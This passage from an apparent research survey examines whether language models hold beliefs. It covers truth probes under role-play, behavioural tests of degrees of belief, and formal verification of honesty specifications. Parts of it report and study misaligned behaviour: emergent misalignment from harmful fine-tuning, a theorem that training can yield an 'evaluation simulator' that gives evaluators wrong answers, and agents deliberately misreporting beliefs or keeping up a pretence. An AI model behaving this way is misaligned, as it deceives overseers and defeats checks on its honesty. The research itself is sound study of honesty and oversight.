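A model playing Charles Darwin will deny knowing about DNA. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether such role-play also changes the readings of truth probes. They had models, mainly Llama-3.3-70B, play ten historical figures and five invented characters typical of their times. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that people of the era believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 false statements on similar topics that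 the character would also have rejected. Because both sets are false, any difference in probe readings between them should come from the character's opinions.

They induced the characters by describing them in the prompt, listing up to 32 biographical facts without giving a name, fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character, or using open character training. The last method trains the model to respond according to a written account of the character's outlook, then trains it on self-descriptions in the character's voice. For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow harmful material, here bad medical advice, makes it behave badly in general.

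They rescaled each probe so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. The lift is how much the training raised the score of false statements. Two behavioural tests were adapted from the work on implanted beliefs. One measured whether the model stood by a false claim after the challenge "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and the other measured whether it reasoned from the claim when answering another question.

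| Training | Lift | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row comes from different statements, and its lift is for the category that moved most, which included denials of historical atrocities, so the rows are not strictly comparable. In the first row, the fine-tuned model identified itself as the character in 98% of its answers, yet the false claims of the era scored only 0.43 on average, while claims that were both true and accepted at the time scored 0.86. The probe could still separate true claims from false ones while the model was in character. Describing the character in the prompt or listing biographical facts also changed the model's answers much more than the probe's scores.

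For all 15 characters, prompting and fine-tuning shifted the probe's results in favour of false claims the character would have believed over those it would have rejected, but not by enough to make the believed claims look true. The shift doesn't seem to come from the probe detecting what the character would say, since the direction separating the two sets of claims was almost perpendicular to the truth direction.

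The challenge is an imperfect test of belief, because expert disagreement is evidence that may reasonably change a believer's mind. But the fine-tuned model stood by true claims of the era 64.9% of the time, so it didn't withdraw every claim that was challenged. It often withdrew a false claim while still speaking as the character, as we would expect if it had been supposing the claim or attributing it to the character.

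Open character training is harder to classify. The model defended its claims about as often as the misaligned model did, but the lift was much smaller, at 0.12. That matches the lift the researchers report for layer 30, where probes trained on plain text ranked statements in chat format no better than chance. At layer 56, where those probes did work, the lift was 0.20. So the probe may have missed part of the change, or the training may have led the model to accept the claims firmly while believing them only a little.

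Behaviour alone may not settle such cases. In *Mask or Mind?*, Berger and Dung (2026) argue that role-playing a belief is inherently hard to distinguish from holding it, because playing a character well means behaving as someone with that character's beliefs would. They add that it is often unclear what theories of role-play predict. Probes are useful because their results can differ from what the character says, as they did in this experiment.

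### Who the believer is

A model may deny that the aether exists in one conversation and affirm it while playing Darwin in another. Whether anyone then has contradictory beliefs depends on who the believer is. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers asks what entity has a language model's quasi-beliefs, setting aside whether language models have genuine beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p, so even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of an apartment has quasi-beliefs.

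Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, sets out the four candidates for the LLM interlocutor. The weights are numbers that do nothing until a computer runs them. A particular piece of hardware serves many users at once, and a conversation can move between machines. A virtual instance, one model running across several machines over time, is also unsuitable because a company can switch models partway through a conversation without seeming to end it. Chalmers therefore favours the thread, a series of processing steps in which each step receives the conversation so far from the one before.

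Congdon objects that a single prompt asking a model to play a villain can reverse its quasi-beliefs, which makes them look more like predictions about a context than psychological states. This is a good objection to reading beliefs from what a model says, but a weaker one to decoding them, since the probe scores in the role-play experiment changed much less than the answers did.

Other researchers focus on the character a model plays. Shanahan and colleagues (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, hold that the underlying system has no beliefs and that a character only appears to have them. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan explains that belief in the fullest sense requires the ability to check one's words against the world, which a simple chatbot lacks. He adds that as systems gain ways to do this, it becomes more appropriate to speak literally of their beliefs.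 Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly deal with.

Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, hold that characters really have beliefs. They are replying to Jonathan Birch, who regards a lasting character as an illusion because data centres in different cities may process successive steps of a conversation. Birch compares this to seeing a different doctor at each appointment, each with only the previous doctor's notes. Keeling and Street answer that, unlike the doctors, copies of a model are exact functional duplicates. They also think the character was never inside the model, because the user and the model create it together, as players do in Dungeons and Dragons.

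We can't settle the matter by asking a model what it means by "I", because models can be trained to identify with their weights, a single instance or a whole family of models, among other things (*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, 2026).

The answer determines which inputs a decoding definition should cover. We write h(c, s) for the activation at the end of statement s after context c, where c includes any instructions and earlier conversation.

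| Believer | Inputs | Condition for believing p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The weights | s after contexts drawn from a stated distribution | The score is at least τ in nearly all of them |
| One conversation | s after that conversation's history | The score is at least τ there |
| A character | s after every context that evokes the character | The score is at least τ in nearly all of them |

Suppose a statement scores 0.1 in 90 of 100 contexts and 0.9 in the ten where the model plays Darwin. With τ = 0.8, the belief can be assigned to each of those ten conversations and to Darwin, but not to the weights. It could be assigned to the weights if the distribution consisted mostly of conversations with Darwin, so assigning beliefs to the weights also requires choosing a distribution of contexts. It also can't account for a change of belief during a conversation, because the weights stay fixed. *Accumulating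 Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) counts any change in stated belief or behaviour after further reading or discussion as a shift in belief, which makes sense only if beliefs can belong to something shorter-lived than the weights.

A definition of what a character believes needs different labels. A decoder trained on what is true will mostly classify claims that the aether exists as false, even when the model is playing Darwin, so researchers would have to label statements by what Darwin thought. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition would then count against a decoder that correctly identified Darwin's false beliefs. Researchers would also have to know which contexts evoke Darwin, and a list of biographical facts can do so without naming him. Activations might help with this, since Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*,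 found a direction in a small Llama model that separates honest characters from deceptive ones. But using them would require a second decoder, with its own family and training data. If Keeling and Street are right that part of the character's mind is in the user's brain, even a second decoder would not be enough, because it would decode only the network's activations.

The conversation is the easiest believer to define, because every activation belongs to exactly one conversation. This choice also fits a definition that attributes belief relative to an input, as long as the input includes everything said so far. But we can know which conversation an activation belongs to without knowing whether the network believes, accepts or merely supposes what we decode from it.

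## Beliefs inferred from behaviour

When the evidence, the stakes or the task changes, a system acts differently depending on whether it believes a claim, accepts it or merely supposes it. We might therefore define belief by behaviour alone, so that we would not need to choose a decoder to read the activations.

### The interpretationist definition

Interpretationists define beliefs by behaviour. In Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's 2025 version, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it has them and is rational. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that beliefs and desires explain much of what people do but add nothing to a physical explanation of why an apple falls. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Daniel Dennett's view that any system whose behaviour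 we can predict well in this way, whatever is inside it, is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

On this view, an interpreter has to infer beliefs and desires together, because different combinations of them can explain the same action. Someone who waters a plant might want it to live and believe that the soil is dry, or want it to die and believe that it has already had too much water. The interpreter therefore needs to see many actions before attributing either belief.

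Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, used a simpler behavioural test, which counts a model as believing whatever it consistently says when asked. For example, they checked whether models that agreed that birds have wings and a blackbird is a bird also agreed that blackbirds have wings. They acknowledge that question-answering gives only a narrow view of a model's beliefs. A model could pass this test without ever acting on its answers.

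### One hidden number for sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single degree of belief can predict many kinds of answer. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case, they asked for 16 answers in separate conversations:

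| Prompts | What the model had to give |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | A probability between 0 and 1 |
| 1 | A rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| 1 | The range that contains the probability |
| 1 | A plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient |
| 4 | The same decision, with a stated probability above which to say yes |
| 4 | Whether to accept a bet on the event |
| 4 | The same decision, with stated costs for each kind of error |

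The last three kinds of prompt match. A bet that wins r points or loses one is worth taking when pr − (1 − p) is positive, that is, when p is above 1/(r + 1). Someone who cares only about expected points should therefore accept a bet that wins four points exactly when they would act on a stated threshold of 20%.

Smolin and Wilder's statistical model assigns each case one hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the language model's degree of belief. A response function for each prompt turns z into a probability for each possible answer. For the yes-or-no prompts, the function is

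logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β logit(z), where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)).

Each prompt has its own α and β, and β must be positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. If α = 2.2 and β = 2, the language model outputs "yes" 10% of the time at z = 0.1, half the time at z = 0.25 and 90% of the time at z = 0.5. The numerical probability varies randomly, with an average of z. Once z is fixed, the statistical model treats the 16 answers as independent, so z has to account for any correlation between them.

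They fitted the functions on some cases and tested them on others. For each new case, they estimated z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two possible values. For highly capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The fit was much worse for less capable models, whose decisions rose with z only weakly and noisily. These models also often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision without one. This difference largely disappeared in the most capable model.

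For the strongest models, the predictions remained accurate even when the researchers fitted the functions in two domains and predicted decisions in the third. For the best models, asking once for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of using all the other answers. So at least in one-off decisions like these, capable models act much as though they have a degree of belief and can report it.

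The researchers also tested whether that belief belongs to the weights or to a conversation. They had two language models reason five times about each of 30 cases per domain, then sampled five probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers given after one piece of reasoning helped predict decisions made after another, but usually less well than answers given after the same reasoning as the decision. Beliefs therefore seem to depend partly on the weights and partly on the conversation so far.

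### What flexible response functions could hide

Smolin and Wilder point out that if the response functions are flexible enough, a single number can encode any behaviour. For example, we could write a model's 13 yes-or-no decisions as 13 binary digits and let z be the number they form. If each response function returned one digit of z, together they would reproduce every decision, but z would not be a degree of belief in anything.

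Testing on unseen answers rules out this code if the digits are unrelated, because knowing some digits would not help to predict the rest. But it doesn't rule out every strange pattern. Suppose a model accepts the bet that wins two points for exactly the patients for whom it refuses the bet that wins 19. An interpreter who had seen one choice could predict the other perfectly, and flexible response functions would fit both. No degree of belief could explain this pattern, since anyone who takes the worse bet should also take the better one. Requiring β to be positive excludes it, because "yes" then can't become more likely on one bet as it becomes less likely on the other.

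The response functions therefore raise the same problem as the decoder family V. If any decoder is allowed, every network counts as believing all the truths it reads, and if any response function is allowed, one number fits any set of answers. In both cases the verdict is informative only because of the restrictions, so defining belief by behaviour replaces the choice of decoder with a choice of response functions.

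### Where the restrictions come from

Decision theory gives a reason for requiring "yes" to become more likely as z rises. Suppose a model has to decide whether to screen a patient who is ill with probability p, and let u be the value it places on each outcome. Its expected gain from screening is

p [u(screen, ill) − u(don't, ill)] + (1 − p) [u(screen, well) − u(don't, well)].

If the model prefers to screen ill patients and not to screen healthy ones, the first bracket is positive and the second negative, so the gain rises with p. A model that tends to choose the better option will therefore screen more often as p rises, even if it sometimes makes mistakes.

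In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) derive two conditions from a much more general account of nearly rational choice, which includes agents that choose partly at random or dislike departing from a default policy. One condition, which generalises the argument about screening, is that as the probability of illness rises, choices must shift towards actions that are worth relatively more if the patient is ill.

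The other condition, sufficiency, requires the reported probability to reflect all the information about the outcome that the agent uses to make its choice. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease and diagnoses 40 of them with it. If 20 of those 40 have the disease but only 10 of the other 60 do, the model's decisions used information that its reports left out. Yamin and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, the behaviour is exactly what some nearly rational agent with the reported beliefs would produce.

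They tested GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations of model and task, though often only narrowly. Adding the model's decision to its reported probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and 15% for Llama. Only one combination clearly violated the other condition.

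These restrictions are better justified than linearity because they follow from what acting on a belief involves, whatever the believer is made of. No account of belief implies that a network must store truth along a straight line. The exact shape of the response functions also made little difference to the results. When Smolin and Wilder allowed any rising curve made of straight pieces joined at fixed points, the predictions were almost exactly as accurate. By contrast, switching from linear to nonlinear probes completely changed the results for black and white squares in Othello-GPT.

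Besides decision theory, Yamin and colleagues need to assume that what an agent values doesn't depend on the evidence it has seen. A model that screens everyone over 60 may believe that older people are more likely to be ill, or it may simply prefer to screen them. If its preferences could depend on a patient's age and every other detail, we could explain any behaviour without mentioning beliefs. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that no observation could distinguish the two explanations, and choose to attribute whatever predicts the outcome to belief.

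### Interpretations that fit equally well

W. V. Quine argued in 1960 that incompatible translations of a language could fit everything its speakers do, and Donald Davidson developed the argument for beliefs. The same problem arises when we infer a model's beliefs from its bets. Suppose a model declines a bet that wins four points or loses one, but accepts a bet that wins nine or loses one. These choices fit a model that thinks the event has a 15% chance and cares equally about points won and lost, but they also fit one that thinks the chance is 25% and counts each lost point double.

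The 2026 conference abstract *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* raises this problem for thought logging, Chalmers's proposal to build a system that records an AI's important attitudes as they occur. A log for a chess program might list the goal of winning, then a judgement, with credence 0.8, that a certain queen move will win. The abstract argues that if several sets of attitudes fit the AI equally well, there may be no unique log to recover, and the entries in any log will depend on choices the interpreter has already made. We would then have to reject interpretationism or find constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

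In Smolin and Wilder's method, such constraints would have to fix both the scale and the direction of z. If we replace z with a number w, where logit(w) is half of logit(z), and double every β, the predictions for every yes-or-no decision stay the same. But a case with z = 0.85 now has w = 0.70, so with a threshold τ of 0.8, the language model believes the statement on the z scale and has no opinion on the w scale. We could also replace z with 1 − z and make every β negative. The model would then believe that ill patients are healthy and want to screen healthy people, but it would make the same decisions.

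The reported probabilities rule out both alternatives, because the statistical model requires them to average z. This assumes that the language model reports its own beliefs correctly on average. There is some support for this in the strongest model, which was equally likely to say yes or no when z was close to the threshold implied by its instructions. If its reports were exaggerated, its decisions would have to be distorted in the same way to produce this match. The order of the cases doesn't depend on the reports in the same way. Once we know which way the scale runs, the decisions can show which of two patients the model thinks is more likely to be ill. The indeterminacy therefore affects a definition with a threshold much more than it affects comparisons.

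Evidence from inside the system might rule out more interpretations. Chalmers notes that Davidson allowed an interpreter to use only behaviour, while David Lewis allowed all the physical facts about a person. For a network, those facts include its weights and activations. If we found a state that doubled the importance of lost points, for example, we would have reason to prefer the second interpretation of the bets. But we would first have to interpret that state, and Chalmers says that theories that interpret states by their use often leave many indeterminacies too.

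### Whether to start with behaviour

Herrmann and Levinstein argued in 2024 for looking inside language models because the models' behaviour offered so little evidence of what they believed. The models did no long-term planning, had no bodies and only output probabilities for the next token, but researchers could inspect and change every activation.

The point about behaviour is much weaker now that language models act as agents. In the version of their paper published in 2026, Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that break a goal into parts, write and test code across many files, and revise their plans when something fails. The agent's beliefs about the code are a natural explanation for this behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein still see three complications: users set the agents' goals, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and training may produce only shallow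 habits that vary with the prompt.

The complication about goals may help an interpreter who only wants to know an agent's beliefs. If an agent reliably pursues the goal it was given, we know roughly what it wants and can infer its beliefs from what it does. Smolin and Wilder's bets work this way. The lack of memory is a problem for attributing lasting beliefs to an agent, but not for attributing beliefs it holds during a single conversation.

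Friedman and Duede go further and argue that research should start with behaviour, observed in many different settings. They cite neuroscience research on weakly electric fish, which sense objects with an electric field. Researchers had studied the fish's responses using signals that covered the whole body. When they watched the fish catch prey, they realised that prey produce much narrower signals. Testing with those revealed a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. By studying how a model acts on a claim, researchers could similarly learn what to look for in its activations.

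An agent may not act on what it believes. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the language model gpt-oss-20b moved through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. In three cases, it correctly reported that a wall blocked the direction it had chosen, yet moved that way. An interpreter who saw only the move would infer that the model believed the way was clear. However, the reports came from separate runs, so the model may have represented the wall differently when it moved.

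The researchers also measured the gap between action and belief across 3,194 moves. They used probes to estimate the agent's beliefs about where it was, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open, and they inferred from its choices how much it valued each state. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move minus that of the move the agent made, both calculated from the probes' estimates. It averaged 0.467 when the agent had to move before reasoning and 0.268 when it could reason first, even though the probes located the agent less precisely after reasoning. This suggests that reasoning helps the agent act on information it already has. But the inferred values correctly predicted only 29% of moves in new cases before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Part of the gap may therefore come from errors in the inferred values.

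Behaviour can also be used to test decoders. Suppose a probe reads an accurate record of who is ill that the network never uses. The probe would trivially pass the sufficiency test, because once we know whether a patient is ill, the network's decision adds no information about the illness. But if the network wrongly believes that an ill patient is healthy, it will tend to make the corresponding mistake in all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder's z can explain why those mistakes occur together, but the record can't. Researchers could therefore train a probe to predict z instead of the truth, so that the labels no longer favour the unused record.

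This would not help if a network kept up the same pretence in every answer, because z would then measure the pretended belief and the probe would learn to decode it. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests also can't rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated agent.

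## Decoding definitions as formal specifications of honesty

Tests of honesty cover only the cases that someone tries. A proof could cover every input in a stated range, but it would need a specification, a precise statement of the property to be proved. A usable specification of honesty needs:

- **a definite truth value:** a given network either has the property or lacks it;
- **independence from irrelevant description:** renumbering the neurons or changing their units doesn't alter the verdict;
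- **a stated range of inputs** to which the property applies;
- **a checking procedure** that can establish whether the network has it.

Most properties that researchers verify have a simple form, which *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) writes as

x ∈ D_in ⟹ f(x) ∈ D_out.

A formal specification can require that a network's output f(x) lie in one set whenever its input x lies in another. For example, every image that differs only slightly from a photograph of a stop sign must get the label "stop sign". Such a property involves only inputs and outputs. Honesty also depends on what the network believes, so a specification of honesty must include where the belief comes from.

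### Honesty relative to a subjective model

Friedl and colleagues describe an agent's environment with a causal influence diagram, a graph of chance events, decisions and rewards in which arrows show what influences what. One diagram, M\*, is the true model of the environment. Another, Mᴬ, is the agent's own model, which may be wrong. Suppose someone asks the agent for the value of a variable Y after it has observed o. The answer y is honest if, for every other possible value y′,

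Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | o),

where the probabilities come from Mᴬ. An honest answer is therefore the agent's best guess, even if the agent is unsure. If the weather reporter gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, rain 0.2 and fog 0.2, its honest answer is "sunshine". A decoding definition with a threshold τ of 0.8 would give the same agent no opinion about whether the sun was shining.

The definition assumes that the two models contain the same variables, so that the agent and its developers can ask and answer questions in shared terms. It also assumes that the agent is never wrong about what it directly observes.

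Given Mᴬ, every answer is either honest or not. But Friedl and colleagues posit Mᴬ without saying how a network's activations determine it. They imagine a football referee who wrongly thinks that the linesmen have taken bribes, ignores their correct report and disallows a valid goal. The referee is honest but mistaken. A developer would have to know a network's subjective model to tell whether it was honestly mistaken, like the referee, or lying.

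The paper cites a theorem that connects an agent's model of its environment to its behaviour. In almost all environments of a certain kind, an agent that acts almost optimally under every change of circumstances must have a model close to the true one. If its observations also determine the answer to a question, its best guess will be correct, so an honest answer will also be true. This result is less useful when an agent may have false beliefs, which is when a definition of honesty matters most.

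### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues prove that rewarding correct answers can fail to produce an honest agent, even if the rewards are perfect during training. In one of their examples, an AI predicts whether pieces of code are correct and a human engineer checks its predictions. The engineer judges all the training examples correctly but would miss subtle bugs in harder code. During training, an AI that reports whether the code is correct would therefore give the same answers as one that reports what the engineer would conclude. On the harder code, the second AI, which the paper calls an evaluation simulator, repeats the engineer's mistakes.

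The theorem assumes that:

- the reward depends on whether the agent's answer matches the evaluator's best guess;
- the evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations but makes some elsewhere;
- the training strategy is indifferent between agents that act optimally in the training situations, meaning that, for all the developers know, it may produce any of them.

The conclusion is that training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof uses two rewards, one for giving the true answer and one for giving the evaluator's answer. Exactly the same policies maximise both rewards in the training situations. An agent that pursues the second reward in every situation is therefore optimal during training, and by the third assumption training may produce it.

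The theorem depends heavily on the third assumption. It shows that a dishonest outcome is possible, not that it is likely, and real training methods may favour one kind of agent. A companion theorem reaches the stronger conclusion that every optimal agent is dishonest if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict.

Both theorems concern feedback on behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work could use interpretability methods to provide feedback. A decoder might distinguish two agents that give identical answers, but if it is trained on the same engineer's labels, it could learn the engineer's opinion instead of the agent's belief. The choice of decoder can then be ambiguous in the same way.

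### A specification with a fixed probe

Replacing the subjective model with a probe gives a specification that a computer can check. Let R be the range of inputs, h(x) the activation on input x, g the probe and τ the threshold:

**For every x in R, if g(h(x)) ≥ τ, the network does not deny p.**

A matching condition can require that the network not assert p when the score is 1 − τ or less. This is weaker than Friedl's definition, because a network can pass by evading the question, and it passes whatever it answers when the score is between 1 − τ and τ.

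Let m(x) be the network's score for answering "false" minus its score for answering "true", so that it denies p when m(x) is positive. If the probe is linear, g(h) = σ(w · h + c), and σ(z) is at least 0.8 exactly when z is at least ln 4, or about 1.39. A violation is then an input x in R with

w · h(x) + c ≥ 1.39 and m(x) > 0.

Attaching the probe to the original network makes a slightly larger network that can output both quantities. The specification then becomes an ordinary statement about that network's inputs and outputs.

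Consider a network with one ReLU neuron, h(x) = max(0, x − 1). Suppose the probe scores p as true when h ≥ 1, and the network denies p when h > 1.5. The specification is violated when both happen. If the neuron is off, h is 0 and the probe does not score p as true, so there is no violation. If it is on, h = x − 1, and a violation requires x > 2.5. The specification therefore holds for all x from 0 to 2.4, but not for all x from 0 to 3. Each case involves only linear inequalities, and verifiers for larger ReLU networks also check such cases.

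Researchers have used this method mostly on vision. A stop sign is practically impossible to describe as a set of constraints on pixels, so Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, let a second network detect the sign. They could then specify that the first network must brake whenever the second detects a stop sign. To check such specifications, they made modest changes to an existing verifier, Marabou. In experiments on networks with at most three small hidden layers, the modified verifier proved that traffic-sign classifiers gave the matching label to every possible input in which a specialised detector recognised a particular sign. It found counterexamples to almost all the other properties they tried.

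Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) came closer to a decoding specification in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*. They studied a network, developed by Audi, that suggests where a car should go next. A small classifier read from a late layer whether the road bent to the right. The property to verify was that the network would never suggest steering far to the left when the classifier detected a right bend. They verified only the layers after the one the classifier read. This is sound because every input produces some activation at that layer, so if no activation leads to a violation, no input does.

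But considering every possible activation is usually too strict. If the probe and the answer are both linear functions of the same activation, some activation will satisfy the probe and produce a denial unless the two functions point in exactly opposite directions. Cheng and colleagues considered only activations within the bounds observed in their training data, and proposed a monitor that raises a warning when the network leaves those bounds. For activations within the bounds, they proved the property about steering far left, but could not prove that the network would never suggest going straight on a right-hand bend.

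*Prophecy* (2025) describes a way to divide a proof between the two halves of a network. The method first finds a pattern of activations that guarantees the desired output, then uses only the earlier layers to prove that every input in the range produces that pattern.

A network can violate a decoding specification of honesty, by denying p when a probe scores p as true, either because the network is lying or because the probe is wrong. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) propose attaching linear probes to image classifiers and searching for inputs that break rules such as "if it is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign". They note that such a rule can similarly fail because a probe wrongly reports "red" or because the classifier misses the sign.

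### How hard the check is

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired earlier proofs about how hard it is to verify ReLU networks. The problem is to decide whether some input that satisfies one set of linear inequalities produces an output that satisfies another. A violation here takes the form of such an input. The problem is NP-complete, which means that evidence of a violation can be checked quickly, but no known algorithm finds that evidence quickly in every case.

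For a ReLU network, the evidence is a list of which neurons are on and which are off. With that list fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming quickly determines whether a violation exists. A network with 20 ReLU neurons has about a million possible lists, and each additional neuron doubles the number. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, but becomes tractable if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit.

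A fixed linear probe keeps the problem in this class, because it adds only one linear inequality. It doesn't make the problem easier in general. If the probe has zero weights and a large constant, it scores every input as true, and the specification requires only that m(x) is never positive. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the best possible way to decide whether a ReLU network ever gives a positive output is essentially to enumerate the regions on which the network is linear. With d inputs and ℓ layers of at most n neurons, the number of regions can grow like n^((ℓ−1)d). For two hidden layers of 100 neurons (ℓ = 3), this expression equals 10⁸ with two inputs and 10⁴⁰ with ten.

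*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that verification is NP-complete even when no layer has more than four neurons. With up to six neurons per layer, a version that allows a small tolerance is NP-complete for smooth activation functions such as GELU, which many language models use. If a network of width four repeatedly processes its own output, with no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide in every case whether it reaches a forbidden state. The theorem doesn't cover the architecture of language models, but they also run repeatedly on their own output, so it is a reason to limit the length of the conversations in R.

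These results describe the worst case, and verifiers often succeed on particular networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of vision transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The benchmark's designers had reduced them to two or three layers and replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify. The task was to prove that changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range would not change the label. A sentence classifier in another benchmark had only 4,000 parameters. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 90,000 times as large as the largest of those vision transformers.

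### Quantifying over decoders

Fixing g before the check departs from the general idea that a network believes p if some decoder in V can read it. A specification could instead quantify over all the decoders in V that classify the labelled statements correctly:

- **Every decoder:** whenever any accurate g in V scores p as true, the network does not deny p.
- **Some decoder:** there is an accurate g in V for which the network never denies what g scores as true.

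A linear probe can usually give a finite list of statements any scores we like if there are fewer statements than dimensions. For any denied statement outside the labelled set, some accurate probe will then score it as true and another will score it as false. The network therefore fails the first version if it denies anything outside that set, even a false statement, while it can deny any of those statements and still pass the second. Limiting the size of the probe's weights makes both versions less extreme, but whether the network passes then depends on the limit.

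The check is also harder when R is a region. With a fixed probe, w is known, so w · h(x) is linear in the activation. If the verifier has to search for w as well as x, the expression multiplies unknowns together. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) shows that a broad class of questions about whether suitable real numbers exist can be translated into linear arithmetic when the ReLU networks involved are given, but that translation does not cover unknown probe weights. The second version is harder still, because the verifier has to find one probe that works for every input.

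The quantified versions become meaningless if the decoders are unrestricted, just as unrestricted alignment maps made causal abstraction trivial. Fixing the probe avoids these problems, but the result then applies only to that probe.

### The same outputs with different verdicts

A specification with a linear V can give different verdicts on two networks that always produce the same outputs. In the earlier example with two signs, a shows whether a statement is plain or negated, b shows whether the city is in the country named, and the statement is true when ab = 1. One network stores (a, b) at the layer we probe, and the other stores (a, ab).

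| Statement | First network | Second network | True? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | Yes |
| Paris is in Italy | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | No |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | No |
| Paris is not in Italy | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) | Yes |

The next stage of the second network multiplies its two coordinates. Since a · ab = a²b = b, this recovers (a, b). Two ReLU neurons can compute each product, so an ordinary network can do this. After that stage, the second network runs exactly like the first, so both give the same output for every statement.

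If the four statements are equally common, linear predictors extract 0 bits about truth from the first network. They extract the full 1 bit from the second network, because its second coordinate is the truth label.

Now suppose both networks deny every true statement. The best linear probe gives every statement a score of ½ on the first network, so the "if" part of the specification never applies and the network passes. On the second network, a probe with a weight of 5 on the second coordinate gives true statements a score of 0.993, so the network fails.

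A representationalist could reply that two systems may behave alike but have different beliefs, and that only the second network has computed the truth by this layer. That is a fair reason to look inside a network, but here the second network immediately undoes the step that distinguishes it from the first. Probing a later layer might give the same result for both networks, but then the beliefs we attribute to a network would depend on which layer we chose.

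Invertible linear re-encodings of the activations don't change what the family of all linear probes can decode. If we replace h with Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, and undo this in the next layer, a linear probe can compensate by replacing w with wA⁻¹. A penalty on large weights removes this invariance. If we multiply every activation by ten, a probe needs weights only a tenth as large to produce the same scores, so the penalty has less effect and the fitted probe is usually more confident.

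A decoder family V that is insensitive to every invertible re-encoding would be far too powerful. If it contains a linear probe, it can produce every possible set of verdicts on any finite set of distinct activations. For any choice of verdicts, some invertible function moves the activations we want to call true to places where the probe scores them as true, and the rest to places where it scores them as false. Because V is closed under re-encoding, it also contains the decoder that applies this function and then the probe. A useful decoder family therefore has to treat some ways of encoding information as more natural than others.

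### Data, threshold and meaning

The specification depends on the training data through the probe's weights. Once the weights are fixed, the check no longer uses the data, but a probe trained on another sample would need a new proof. In an earlier example, two probes that classified the same training statements perfectly gave a new statement scores of 0.12 and 0.98. If the network denied that statement, it would violate only the specification based on the second probe.

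Raising the threshold makes the specification easier to satisfy. With τ = 0.95, the probe's sum has to reach 2.94 instead of 1.39, so fewer inputs meet the condition and every network that passed before still passes. At a high enough threshold, no input in R qualifies, and the network passes regardless of its output. A guarantee should therefore state how many inputs in R reach the threshold.

Close to the threshold, the verdict can also depend on the computer. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verifiers use exact real numbers in their calculations, while networks run on rounded ones. In 2026, the competition accepted a counterexample as refuting another tool's proof only if it satisfied the specification exactly in one fixed software environment. Counterexamples whose outputs were off by at most 0.0001 avoided a penalty but could not refute a proof. A specification of honesty would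 need a similar rule to have a definite truth value.

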